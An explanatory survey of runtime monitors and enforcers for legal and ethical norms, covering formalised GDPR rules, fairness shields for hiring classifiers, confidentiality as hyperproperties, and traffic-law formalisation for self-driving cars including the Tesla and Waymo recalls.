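Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić set four requirements for a formal version of a law. The rules must be enforceable, the system must have the stated capabilities, the formulas must capture an acceptable reading of the law, and both lawyers and engineers must be able to understand them. Of these, a program can check only enforceability. The researchers started from DAPRECO, a collection of over 900 formulas for the GDPR, and found inaccuracies in it. No legal experts took part in this preliminary study, so it doesn't show whether the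 corrected formulas would satisfy a lawyer.

Such a formula is easy to get wrong. Basin and colleagues' 2025 overview gives a version of the deletion rule that requires the application, at some moment within 30 days of a user's request, to delete every item that counts as that user's personal data. The formula treats "item *d* is personal data of user *u*" as an event that the system reports at particular moments. Under a literal reading, any moment in that period without such a report satisfies the formula, because there is then nothing to delete. An application could therefore ignore every request and still comply, unless the system reports, at every moment, everything it holds about the user.

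### When enforcers conflict

Halting monitors are easy to combine. Suppose one monitor enforces a robot's speed limits, another enforces privacy rules, and either can stop the robot. Stopping early can't break any policy that a halting monitor can enforce, so neither monitor can cause a violation of the other's policy. Schneider shows that the two together enforce both policies. The combination is never contradictory, but it may be too strict to be useful, since two reasonable policies can leave the robot with nothing it may do except stop.

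Enforcers that cause actions are different, because enforcing one rule can mean breaking another. Suppose a patient asks a hospital to erase a record that another law requires the hospital to keep for ten years. An enforcer for the erasure rule must cause the deletion, while an enforcer for the retention rule must suppress it, so the hospital breaks one of the rules either way. The GDPR avoids this clash by exempting data that an organisation must keep by law. Hublet and colleagues' erasure formula leaves out this exemption, so their enforcer would delete the record.

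One kind of conflict between rules arises only when one rule requires the enforcer to cause an event that another requires it to suppress. In Hublet and colleagues' specification, no event is both causable and suppressable, so they can join all their rules into a single formula and prove that it is enforceable. The underlying conflict may still exist outside the formula. Suppose an application combines data from Alice and Bob, and Alice asks to see the result. Granting her request might reveal data that Bob has not agreed to share. The researchers gave priority to consent, so the application shows Alice only what Bob's choices allow, although the log still records that she received access.

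Compatible rules can also fail if separate enforcers apply them. Suppose one enforcer deletes data and another notifies other organisations of deletions. If the notification enforcer checks first, it finds no deletion to report. The other enforcer then deletes the data, and nobody tells the other organisations. Using a single enforcer for all the rules avoids this, as does repeating the checks until no enforcer adds anything. Halting monitors don't need such coordination.

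### Three web applications

Hublet and colleagues tested their GDPR system on a microblogging service, a conference paper manager and a health record manager. Developers have to write applications in a Python-like language that tracks the identifiers, but the researchers could reuse most of the original code. The privacy-specific parts came to 16, 47 and 25 lines, less than 10% of each application.

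On ordinary pages, responses took at most about ten times as long as in versions without privacy enforcement, but they stayed below 75 milliseconds, which users would hardly notice. Waiting for the enforcer's verdicts took 70 to 90% of the running time.

To estimate coverage, the researchers used a public list of GDPR fines. The articles their system addresses appeared in 66% of the violations on the list in May 2023. They call this a rough upper limit. It includes articles for which the system offers only a starting point, and a fine that cites an article may concern a part the enforcer doesn't handle.

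The rule on consent also has a large loophole. The GDPR allows organisations to use data without consent if they have another legal ground, such as a contract. In Hublet and colleagues' system, an application can claim such a ground with a single instruction. The enforcer records the claim but can't check whether it is valid, so a company can satisfy the rule by claiming a ground for every use. If a user later objects, the enforcer blocks further use.

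### An independent test

In *Making Web Applications GDPR Compliant*, Kalinowski, Klein and colleagues (2025) tested this system alongside two others, RuleKeeper and Fontus. With a legal expert, they chose 16 GDPR requirements that software can enforce. Each had to correspond to a technical feature that testers could observe, and none could depend on a subjective reading of the law or on how a company is organised. They then built a small blog application that stores users' interests and email addresses, and ran it in all three systems. For each requirement, they checked whether each system's designers claimed to support it, whether the code implemented it, and whether it worked in the test.

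| System | Requirements enforced (of 16) | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| RuleKeeper | 4, one of them in part | Purpose limitation, data minimisation, confidentiality (without integrity), legal basis |
| Fontus | 2 | Purpose limitation, legal basis |
| Hublet and colleagues | 5 | Legal basis, consent, transparency, correction of data, data portability |

Only the requirement of a legal basis worked in all three, and a person still has to decide which basis applies.

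Hublet and colleagues' system deletes data on request but does not fully meet the GDPR's erasure requirements. It does not erase data that the organisation no longer needs, or data for which the user has withdrawn consent and no other legal basis remains. It failed on purpose limitation because its browser extension applies a user's choice to a whole form. Someone who agrees to marketing emails also agrees to marketing uses of everything else in the form, unless they find an undocumented menu for individual fields. The system also contains code for objecting to the use of data, but users cannot reach it.

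All these failures can occur even though the formula has been proved enforceable, because the proof covers only the formula. Some involve duties that the formula leaves out, and others involve how users' choices reach the enforcer.

The test also showed that the system was far from ready for everyday use. One page took about six times as long with enforcement as without it, in line with the original measurements. The application crashed when several users were active at once, so Kalinowski and colleagues could measure it only with a single user. RuleKeeper and Fontus both handled 500 simultaneous users. When every user had consented, RuleKeeper increased response time by 65% and Fontus by about 1,300%.

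### Checking the log afterwards

A program that only checks logs needs to observe events but not to suppress or cause them, so it can detect a missed deadline that it had no power to prevent. In *Monitoring the GDPR*, Arfelt, Basin and Debois (2019) tested this on a log of 12,151 events from 587 applications to a Danish foundation that gives grants to lawyers and architects. The log entries had titles such as "Review" and "Payout", so they first had to work out which GDPR action each one stood for. For example, "Application received" counted as consent, because applicants had to tick a consent box before they could submit the form. This rule is a constitutive norm, and writing it required knowledge of the foundation.

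The program found 17 violations. In seven cases, applicants had supplied a bank account number before the foundation approved their grant, when it had no legal ground to process the number. In another, the foundation paid out money without any recorded approval. The foundation also never deleted the data of eight applicants who withdrew. The last violation was a payment recorded after the case was closed. The log dates from before the GDPR, so the foundation had not broken the law.

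The example of the payment recorded late shows an advantage of checking afterwards. An enforcer that blocked every use of data from closed cases would have prevented the system from recording a payment that had already gone out, leaving the accounts wrong. An auditor can see that the mistake was trivial and let it pass.

### What no monitor can check

Arfelt and colleagues also went through all 99 articles of the GDPR to find those that a program can't check from a log. Some don't affect whether an organisation complies, such as the rules for national authorities. Others concern how the organisation is set up. For example, it must appoint a data protection officer, and this happens so rarely that a person can easily check it.

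A larger obstacle is that many articles regulate the content of messages or data. An organisation has to give users certain information when it collects their data, and keep that data accurate. A program can verify that a message went out, but not that its content is adequate. Arfelt and colleagues therefore suggest that a human auditor judge once whether the organisation's standard reply meets the law, while the program checks that every user who should get the reply does. The same division of work could apply to a care robot's refusals, with a lawyer approving the wording of the explanation and the monitor checking that the robot never refuses without one.

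Storage limitation is one of two principles that are hard to monitor even though they are easy to write as formulas. It forbids an organisation from keeping personal data longer than it needs. Arfelt and colleagues formalise this as "whatever the organisation collects, it eventually deletes". This is a liveness property, so a violation can't be detected from a log, because the deletion could still happen later. A time limit would make violations detectable, but someone has to choose the limit for each purpose. Fontus lets developers attach such a limit to each item of data, but it doesn't delete expired items.

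Data minimisation, which allows an organisation to collect only the data it needs for its purpose, is harder to monitor. Arfelt and colleagues try the formula "whatever the organisation collects, it eventually uses", and find it both impossible to monitor and probably too strict. For example, an airline asks passengers for an emergency contact that it will use only after an accident. On almost every flight, it deletes the contact unused, which violates the formula even though the airline was right to collect it.

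RuleKeeper nevertheless passed Kalinowski and colleagues' test for data minimisation. Its developers list the data that an application may use for each purpose, and the system blocks requests for anything else. When the test application tried to fetch users' complete records for marketing, RuleKeeper blocked the request because the list for that purpose contained only email addresses. The list may itself contain more than the purpose requires, as Kalinowski and colleagues note, so the developers still have to judge what is necessary.

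Basin and colleagues' overview explains that a monitor can't take over that judgement because observing individual runs isn't enough to enforce data minimisation. Finding out whether the airline needed the emergency contact requires comparing the uneventful flight with one on which something went wrong.

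## Fairness and confidentiality as norms about more than one action

Like data minimisation, fairness and confidentiality depend on comparisons, and what a monitor can enforce depends on what must be compared. Some fairness rules require comparing only decisions the system has made, while others also cover people who may never apply. Confidentiality requires comparing whole runs of the system, only one of which takes place.

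### Equal acceptance rates in a batch

Suppose a company uses a classifier, a program that recommends accepting or rejecting each job applicant. Ten people apply from group A and ten from group B, and the classifier accepts six from A and four from B. The acceptance rates are 0.6 and 0.4, a gap of 0.2. Demographic parity requires this gap to be zero or small. If the company permits a gap of 0.15, the batch breaks the rule. Rejecting one more applicant from A would lower that group's rate to 0.5 and the gap to 0.1. Accepting one more from B instead would also lower the gap to 0.1.

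The rule covers twenty decisions, all in one run. Any violation can be identified by the twentieth decision and can't be undone later, so the rule is a safety property. The end of the batch serves as a deadline, like the thirty-minute limit in the equal-attention rule. An enforcer that can change decisions can therefore enforce the rule exactly, preventing every batch that breaks it and allowing every batch that complies.

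*Algorithmic Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2025) points out that researchers have traditionally measured fairness once, on a fixed dataset. It distinguishes the outcomes of a sequence of decisions from the probabilities behind them, just as a series of coin tosses differs from the bias of the coin. The difference matters in small batches. If a classifier accepted everyone with probability 0.5, regardless of group, the gap would still exceed 0.15 in about half of all batches like this one. So a gap of 0.2 is weak evidence that a classifier is biased, and using an unbiased classifier does not guarantee that a batch will comply.

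### Treating similar people alike

Individual fairness requires similar decisions for similar people. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) defines it with two thresholds, so that if two people differ by at most ε, the decisions about them may differ by at most δ. The global version covers every pair of possible applicants, while the runtime version covers only pairs who actually apply.

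A monitor for the runtime version compares each new applicant with all earlier ones. It reports every similar person who received a different decision, so that an expert can review the cases. The monitor has to store all past decisions, whereas a monitor for demographic parity needs only four counters. An alarm proves that the classifier also violates the global version, but the classifier may violate it without causing an alarm, because two similar people whom it would treat differently may never both apply.

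The runtime version is a safety property, but preventing violations is harder than detecting them. Suppose applicants count as similar if their scores are within 3 points, and the company has accepted someone with 60 and rejected someone with 56. The next applicant scores 58 and is similar to both, so either decision violates the norm. Over a long enough run, the only certain way to avoid this is to give everyone the same decision. The global version has the same problem at the boundary between accepting and rejecting, and Gupta and colleagues consider that version impossible to achieve in practice.

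### Comparing whole runs

A care robot can reveal that a resident is ill by refusing to answer questions only about residents who are ill. If it refuses to answer questions about any resident, the refusal reveals nothing. A monitor that observes a single run, in which a visitor asks about a resident and the robot replies "I can't discuss that," can't distinguish the two cases, so it will either let a leak through or block a harmless answer.

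Requirements like this are called hyperproperties. A property is a set of runs, whereas a hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs. A system satisfies a hyperproperty if the complete set of runs it can produce is one of those sets. Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2022), in *Runtime Enforcement of Hyperproperties*, write them in HyperLTL, which adds "for all runs" and "for some run" to LTL. One standard requirement, observational determinism, looks like this for the robot:

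∀π ∀π′ ((*answer* in π ↔ *answer* in π′) W ¬(*question* in π ↔ *question* in π′))

The operator W works like U, except that its second part need never come true. The formula requires the robot to give the same answers in any two runs for as long as the visitor asks the same questions. It does not mention the diagnosis, so the diagnosis must not affect the answers.

Schneider notes that monitors meant to prevent leaks enforce a stricter rule, such as a ban on sending messages after reading a file. That ban protects the file, but it would also stop a robot that had read a resident's medical record from telling visitors when dinner is.

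Halting a system can reveal a secret. If a monitor shuts the robot down whenever it is about to mention an illness, visitors can infer the illness from the shutdown. Coenen and colleagues give this as a reason to correct a system's output instead of stopping it.

Their enforcer works exactly when it can monitor a known number of runs side by side. It turns the requirement into an ordinary LTL formula about all the runs together, then solves a game, much as a shield does. In a test with a protocol that shares a resource between two processes, preparing the enforcer took 313 seconds for pairs of runs and didn't finish within two hours for more than two. Once prepared, the enforcer handled pairs of 10,000-step runs in under 0.2 seconds.

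A care robot has one conversation after another, and their number isn't fixed in advance. Coenen and colleagues prove that in this setting no algorithm can decide in general whether a requirement is enforceable. Their enforcer can still try to make the current conversation consistent with all earlier ones. The robot's first answer to a question would then fix its later answers to the same question. If it had once said that a resident was well, it would have to keep saying so after he fell ill, which would keep his diagnosis confidential but would be a lie.

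*Efficient Monitoring of Hyperproperties using Prefix Trees* (2021) mentions another technique, secure multi-execution, which runs a program several times at different security levels. The copy that talks to visitors would never receive the diagnosis, so its answers couldn't reveal it. This suits conversation better than physical behaviour, because the robot has only one body and a visitor can see how often it goes into a resident's room.

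Observation alone cannot reveal violations of some requirements, even to a monitor that remembers every run. Opacity, for example, requires every run to look, to an outsider, like some run that began without a secret. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa, 2025) explains that a monitor can never establish a violation of opacity by observation alone, because the matching run may still appear. The paper therefore gives the monitor a generator, a function that constructs candidate runs. If the generator covers every run that could begin without a secret and none of them matches the observed run, the monitor can report a violation. The monitor then relies on someone's knowledge of the system, as a shield relies on its model.

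### How a fairness shield works

Group fairness over a batch needs none of this, because the shield can count everything relevant as it happens. *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) places a shield between the classifier and the final decision. For each applicant, the shield receives the person's group, the classifier's recommendation and the cost of overriding it, but not the person's qualifications. In the paper's hiring example, the cost reflects the classifier's confidence, so overriding a borderline recommendation has a lower cost than overriding a clear one.

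The shield must keep the gap within the limit at the end of every possible batch, at the lowest expected total cost. An algorithm computes it backwards from the end:

1. Assign each possible final result a cost of zero if the gap is within the limit, and an infinite cost if it isn't.
2. Go back one decision. For each kind of applicant who might come next, compare following the recommendation with overriding it, including the expected cost of what comes later, and keep the cheaper choice.
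3. Average these costs according to how likely each kind of applicant is.
4. Repeat until the start of the batch.

The calculation stays small because it depends only on the number of applicants and acceptances in each group, not their order. It took about a second for a batch of 100.

The company's batch shows how the shield accounts for future decisions. Suppose the company has accepted five of nine applicants from A and four of nine from B, and two applicants remain, first one from A and then one from B. Suppose also that the shield has this information in advance, though normally it has only probabilities. The classifier recommends accepting the applicant from A, and overriding this would carry a penalty of 1. There is a 60% chance that the classifier will recommend rejecting the applicant from B, and overriding that would carry a penalty of 5.

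- If the shield accepts the applicant from A, that group's rate becomes 0.6. The shield must then accept the applicant from B as well, because rejecting would leave a gap of 0.2. The expected cost is 0.6 × 5 = 3.
- If the shield rejects the applicant from A, it pays 1 and the rate becomes 0.5. Either decision about the last applicant then keeps the gap within 0.15, so the total cost is 1.

The shield rejects the applicant from A, although there was a 40% chance that no override would have been necessary.

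If the shield's probabilities are wrong, it may override more decisions than it needs to, but the result is still fair. This guarantee is stronger than that of the hot-water tank's shield, which depended on an accurate model. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) covers fairness shields and collision-avoidance shields for simulated cars in a single formal framework.

The shield can always comply by accepting everyone or rejecting everyone, and occasionally it has no other option. Suppose the gap between the two groups' acceptance rates must stay below 0.05, and the first nineteen of twenty applicants all come from group A. If the last one comes from group B, B's acceptance rate will be either 0 or 1. To guarantee compliance, the shield must therefore have accepted all nineteen or none of them.

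Cano and colleagues tested the shields on four datasets with five ways of training the classifier, four of them designed to make it fairer. Classifiers with a shield never broke the limit, while those without one broke it in 44% of cases for demographic parity and 65% for equal opportunity, which compares acceptance rates only among people who turn out to be qualified.

But the shields reduced accuracy. With a permitted gap of 0.1, the average loss for demographic parity was usually under 3% and always under 9%. For equal opportunity on German Credit, a dataset of loan applicants, the loss exceeded 50%, which would make the classifier useless. Equal opportunity also requires knowing afterwards who was qualified, and an employer seldom learns this about people it rejected.

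### Fairness at every check

A company that hires all year may have to show at regular intervals that its decisions since the start have been fair. Using the same shield for each period doesn't guarantee this. Suppose one applicant from A and nineteen from B apply in the first period, and the company rejects them all. In the second period, nineteen from A and one from B apply, and the company accepts them all. The gap in acceptance rates is zero in each period, but over both periods the company has accepted 19 of 20 applicants from A and 1 of 20 from B, a gap of 0.9.

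Cano and colleagues propose three shields for this setting, each with an assumption about who applies:

- Static-Fair uses the same shield in every period anyway. It guarantees fairness only if both groups have equally many applicants in each period.
- Static-BW keeps each group's acceptance rate within a fixed band in every period, such as 0.40 to 0.55. Combining periods can't push a rate out of the band. For a band of width 0.15, the guarantee needs at least seven applicants from each group per period.
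- Dynamic computes a new shield for each period that takes past decisions into account. It also needs enough applicants from both groups. If the limit is 0.15 and the gap so far is zero, fourteen from each are enough.

When their assumptions fail, Static-BW and Dynamic stop intervening. In simulations of ten periods with 50 decisions each, the results were:

| Shield | Demographic parity: assumption held | Demographic parity: fair | Equal opportunity: assumption held | Equal opportunity: fair |
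|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static-Fair | 0% | 95.7% | 0% | 100% |
| Static-BW | 43.8% | 83.1% | 4.1% | 56.4% |
| Dynamic | 100% | 100% | 49.8% | 100% |

Static-Fair did well although its assumption never held, so it seems to be a good rule of thumb without a guarantee. Dynamic was always fair, but for equal opportunity its proof covered only about half of the cases.

### Energy shields

A shield that enforces only a limit on the gap can let the gap stay close to that limit indefinitely. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) therefore separates a range that the system should always stay within, which is a safety property, from a tighter long-run target, which is a liveness property.

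In a simple version of the problem, two firms bid equally for advertising space, so each should get about half of it. Firm A's share may vary between 0.4 and 0.6, but in the long run it should be between 0.49 and 0.51. Without a shield, the system shows A's advertisement only 30% of the time. A simple shield intervenes only when the share is about to leave the wider range. If A has had 40 of the first 100 places, the shield gives it the next one, because otherwise its share would fall to 40/101, which is below 0.4. A's share then stays near 0.4, outside the long-run range.

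An energy shield starts earlier and intervenes at random, with a probability that rises as the share moves away from a chosen point. If the shield gives A a fraction *q* of the places meant for its rival, A's share becomes 0.3 + 0.7*q*. This equals 0.5 when *q* is about 0.29, so the designers choose a function that gives this probability at a share of 0.5. The share then settles at 0.5, and the shield keeps reversing 20% of all decisions, the minimum needed to raise the share from 0.3 to 0.5.

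Because the interventions are random, the shield keeps the share within the wider range only with high probability. The proved bound on this probability is loose. When the long-run value is 0.1 away from each end of the range, the bound gives 95% confidence at a particular step only after about 11,800 decisions, so the algorithm that selects the shield calculates the earlier probabilities directly. The shield also needs a starting period, since after four decisions the share can only be a multiple of 0.25.

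Cano and colleagues compared energy shields with two of the earlier ones for demographic parity, processing 500 people in each run. The data were Adult Income (census records), COMPAS (US defendants assessed for their risk of reoffending) and German Credit. The energy shields had a permitted gap of 0.15 and a long-run target of 0.075, while the earlier shields had only the 0.15 limit. Averaged over the classifiers and groups tested on each dataset, the results were:

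| Data | Measure | Energy | Static-Fair | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | Final gap | 0.011 | 0.028 | 0.076 |
| | Decisions reversed | 26.6 | 23.6 | 5.6 |
| COMPAS | Final gap | 0.023 | 0.037 | 0.080 |
| | Decisions reversed | 27.2 | 25.5 | 7.2 |
| German Credit | Final gap | 0.043 | 0.044 | 0.060 |
| | Decisions reversed | 20.2 | 21.4 | 4.9 |

Energy shields ended with the smallest gaps on Adult Income and COMPAS, but had almost no advantage over Static-Fair on German Credit. Dynamic met the 0.15 limit while reversing about a quarter as many decisions as energy shields. If 0.15 is acceptable, the extra reversals are hard to justify, since each one changes a person's outcome.

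### The person whose decision is reversed

The applicant from group A whom the shield rejected has reason to complain. The classifier recommended her, and an equally good applicant from B, or one just like her from A who applied earlier, might well have got the job. A monitor for individual fairness could raise an alarm about the same decision that achieved demographic parity. The gap also did not show that the classifier had treated anyone unfairly, since an unbiased classifier would often produce a gap of that size. An energy shield makes decisions partly at random, so two identical applicants may get different answers.

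The best reply is that a recommendation does not entitle an applicant to be accepted. If the cost of overriding the classifier reflects its confidence, the shield tends to reverse borderline cases, in which the classifier can barely distinguish the applicant from the next one. The company can also set a high cost for turning an acceptance into a rejection, so that the shield tends to accept another applicant from B instead when there is room. Sometimes the job itself requires a balance between groups. Cano and colleagues give the example of a customer service team in a bilingual country, which needs speakers of both languages. If the team already has enough speakers of one language, it does not wrong a candidate who speaks that language by hiring someone who speaks the other.

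This reply depends on the costs being right. In the experiments with the original fairness shields, every override had the same cost, so the shields had no reason to prefer borderline cases. A biased classifier may also assign high confidence to the wrong people. No finite cost can protect a strong applicant who arrives when only a rejection will keep the gap within the limit, because the algorithm assigns infinite cost to a violation. The company could protect that applicant by tolerating an occasional violation, or it could let the shield adjust the recommendations and leave the final decision to a person, as Cano and colleagues suggest for human experts who work with AI assistance. Either option gives up the guarantee that every batch will comply.

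## Traffic law as a test beyond collision avoidance

Self-driving cars show what it takes to get a machine that obeys a safety constraint to obey a wider norm as well. Hiring quotas and medical confidentiality don't show this, because they have little to do with collisions. Engineers have a mature theory of how a car avoids crashing, and legislators have written down how it must behave on the road. The two overlap, because many traffic rules exist to prevent crashes, but a car can meet the theory's conditions and still break the law.

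### A formula for safe distance

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), from the carmakers' supplier Mobileye, proposed a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). No car can guarantee that it will never be in an accident, because when other cars surround it on a motorway, nothing it does can stop one of them from driving into it. RSS therefore aims to guarantee only that the car never causes an accident. The model interprets the duty of care in tort law, under which people must take reasonable care when their acts could harm others.

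Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want a proof of safety because test driving can't supply the evidence. Human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours. Showing that a car is a thousand times safer would take some 30 billion miles of driving, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again.

The best-known part of RSS is a minimum distance to the car in front. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives the formula, which in simpler letters is:

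d = *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)²/2*b* − *w*²/2*B*

The rear car drives at speed *v* and the front car at *w*. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can (*B*), while the rear car accelerates (*a*) for its whole response time (ρ) and then brakes only at a guaranteed minimum rate (*b*). The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

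Suppose both cars drive at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, *a* = 3 m/s² and *B* = 8 m/s². If the rear car guarantees braking at 5 m/s², it must stay 58 metres back. If it guarantees 8 m/s², 21 metres is enough. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave such values to discussion with regulators. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves safety theorems for two cars in one lane, driving in the same direction or towards each other, but it takes the values as given.

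RSS covers little of the road code. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) compares formal rule sets and finds that RSS has rules for safe distance and right of way but none for choosing a lane or overtaking. In *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff object that RSS has "no legal basis" because it doesn't derive from any national law.

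### From the road code to a formula

The alternative is to start from the law, as Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues did for German motorways in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020). They drew each rule from the road code, an international convention, court decisions and lawyers' advice, and restated it in precise ordinary language that lawyers could check. Then they defined the terms and combined them into a formula. Their logic extends LTL with time limits and operators that refer to past states.

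One of the rules is § 4(1) of the road code. It requires a driver, as a rule, to stay far enough behind another vehicle to stop safely even if that vehicle suddenly brakes or stops. Slightly simplified, the formula is:

G ((*same_lane* ∧ *in_front* ∧ ¬O≤3s *cut_in_begins*) → *safe_distance*)

The operator O≤3s means "at some point in the last three seconds". To get from the sentence to the formula, the researchers had to make several choices:

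| In the law | In the formula |
|---|---|
| Behind another vehicle | The two vehicles share at least one lane, and a car straddling a line is in both lanes |
| As a rule | There is one exception: after another vehicle cuts in, the car has three seconds to restore the distance |
| (The law doesn't define cutting in) | The other vehicle is straddling the line and heading into the car's lane |
| Suddenly brakes or stops | The vehicle ahead brakes at 10.5 m/s² |
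| Able to stop safely | The car reacts within 0.3 seconds and brakes at 10 m/s² |

The wording of the law is consistent with three different required distances at 108 km/h. With the values above, the distance is 11 metres. With the one-second reaction time that Esterle and colleagues use, it is 32 metres. If "stops" includes stopping dead, as when the vehicle ahead hits an obstacle, it is 54 metres even with the shorter reaction time.

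The three-second exception also makes the legal rule differ from the safety constraint. Just after a cut-in, the car may be too close to stop in time, but it is not breaking the law. Its collision avoidance must handle a danger that a legal monitor would not report.

Some choices come from case law. The road code lets drivers overtake only at a "substantially higher" speed, and a German court set the minimum difference for trucks at 10 km/h. Esterle and colleagues found no figure for cars, so they used 10 km/h for them too. Other terms have no agreed boundary, because traffic law is as open-textured as any other law. In one project described in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023), a carmaker, a law firm and a software company formalised 111 German rules. They wrote two versions of each rule, one that detects only definite compliance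 and one that detects only definite violations. A person judges any case that triggers neither.

A contradiction in the code is harder to deal with. Where a lane ends, drivers in the continuing lane must let others merge in turn. But traffic on the main carriageway of a motorway has the right of way, and neither rule is an exception to the other. Esterle and colleagues report that merging drivers may not insist on taking turns, and that courts often divide the blame after an accident. They call on lawmakers to clarify the rule.

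### How often human drivers comply

Maierhofer and colleagues checked their motorway formulas against recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles, each a few seconds long:

| Rule | Vehicles that complied |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 63% |
| Keep to the speed limit | 78% |
| Do not brake hard without reason | 95% |
| Do not drive faster than traffic on the left | 99% |
| All the rules checked | 37% |

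When violations are counted per recording, a single moment too close to the vehicle ahead makes the whole recording a violation. Esterle and colleagues instead measured the share of time that drivers at motorway merges were too close, which was about 8% for German drivers and 4% for Chinese drivers. In both countries, roughly one lane change in four left too little room for the vehicle behind. Violation rates can also be used to check the formulas that define a violation. Esterle and colleagues note that a rate near 100% would probably mean that the formula was wrong.

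The intersection study by Maierhofer and colleagues includes a rule for stop signs. A car must stand still within a metre of the line for at least three seconds before crossing, a threshold the researchers chose themselves. About 90% of recorded vehicles counted as compliant, but most of those never passed a stop sign, so the rate among drivers who did must have been much lower. The main cause of violations was drivers rolling slowly over the line without stopping.

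In October 2020, Tesla gave test users of its driver-assistance software a "rolling stop" function, which took a car through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles per hour. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), published by the US vehicle safety regulator, NHTSA, the function worked only if it detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, visibility was good, and no road at the intersection had a speed limit above 30 miles per hour. Otherwise the car stopped.

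These conditions describe a low risk of collision quite well, but the law requires a full stop at a stop sign even when the risk is low. After two meetings with the regulator in January 2022, Tesla disabled the function in 53,822 vehicles. Tesla knew of no crash caused by the function, but the recall report justifies the recall by a possible increase in collisions and doesn't mention that the manoeuvre is illegal. The regulator's tools are for safety defects, so it has to present a breach of the law as a hazard.

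### Rulebooks and the van in the lane

A car sometimes can't obey every rule at once, so it needs a way to choose which one to break. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) describes the method that the self-driving car company nuTonomy used to make this choice.

In a rulebook, a rule is a function that takes a run and returns a number, which is 0 if the run complies and increases with the severity of the violation. A rule on speeding might return the seconds spent above the limit multiplied by the excess speed. The rulebook ranks the rules, though some may have equal rank and some pairs may be unranked. Run *x* is at least as good as run *y* if, for every rule that *x* violates more than *y* does, there is a higher-ranked rule that *x* violates less. Unlike an LTL formula, a rulebook can therefore still be used to compare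 runs when every available run violates a rule.

Suppose a stopped van blocks the lane, and the line to the next lane is solid. Censi and colleagues compare paths like these, scoring each violation as 0 or 1:

| Path | Blocked | Crosses the line | Too close to the van |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive up to the van and wait | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Squeeze past inside the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cross the line and pass with room to spare | 0 | 1 | 0 |

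If the rule against being blocked comes first and the other two have no ranking between them, both ways of passing are better than waiting, and the engineers may choose either. A full ranking settles the choice. The last one below is not among those that Censi and colleagues tried, but it treats the solid line as a firm prohibition:

| Ranking, highest first | Van leaves some room | Van fills the lane |
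|---|---|---|
| Not blocked, clearance, line | Cross the line | Cross the line |
| Not blocked, line, clearance | Squeeze past | Cross the line |
| Line, not blocked, clearance | Squeeze past | Wait |

A rule against collisions ranks above all of these, so the car crosses only when nothing is coming. In tests with nuTonomy's planner, the car crossed the lane boundary under the first ranking and stayed inside it under the second. Under the third, the car has to wait for as long as the van stays. The first two avoid this by giving the car an exception to the ban on crossing that a legislator would normally write.

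A strict ranking can also produce absurd choices, as it did for learning agents that rank norms above reward. If the clearance rule ranks above the rule against crossing a solid line, the car will cross the line to gain one missing centimetre of clearance. Censi and colleagues allow engineers to give two rules equal rank and add their scores, but then someone has to decide how many centimetres of clearance count as much as one crossing.

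### Checking and repairing plans on the road

These comparisons have to happen while the car is moving. If a planned path breaks a rule, the planner can start again, but that takes time. *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Xing and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that repairs the path instead. It combines a solver for logical and numerical conditions with a calculation of all the positions the car could still reach, to determine whether a repair exists and find it if so. In detailed simulators and on real roads, the method brought rule-breaking paths back into compliance in real time.

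Repair works on a plan, so it can catch violations before the car commits them. *ProbGuard* (2025) instead estimates how likely a violation is from the current state and uses that estimate to decide whether to intervene. One of its traffic laws requires a car to move off within 100 time units of the light turning green if nothing is in the way. As with the duty to call a nurse, halting can't prevent the violation, so a warning helps only if the enforcer can also make the car go.

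Recent work has also tried to make rulebooks practical. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) combines a strict ranking with a logic that measures how far a run is from satisfying a formula, which provides the scores the ranking needs. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) applies rulebooks to real-time control. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) addresses uncertain outcomes, which led Neufeld and colleagues to abandon strict ranking in their learning agents.

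### Waymo and the school buses

In Texas, a driver must stop for a school bus that is showing its stop signals and must stay stopped. The formula G (*arm_out* → ¬*pass*) captures most of this rule. It is a safety property, and the car controls whether it passes the bus, so a shield could enforce the rule if the car recognised the signals reliably.

Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly broke the law against passing school buses with their stop arms out. The company explains one cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had features to keep cars from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A release in August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. Some cars then stopped for a bus but drove on while its stop arm was still out, because the software wrongly calculated that they were in the bus's way. Waymo counted 12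 related citations and no collisions. In November, it updated all 3,067 affected vehicles to rank staying stopped above getting out of the way.

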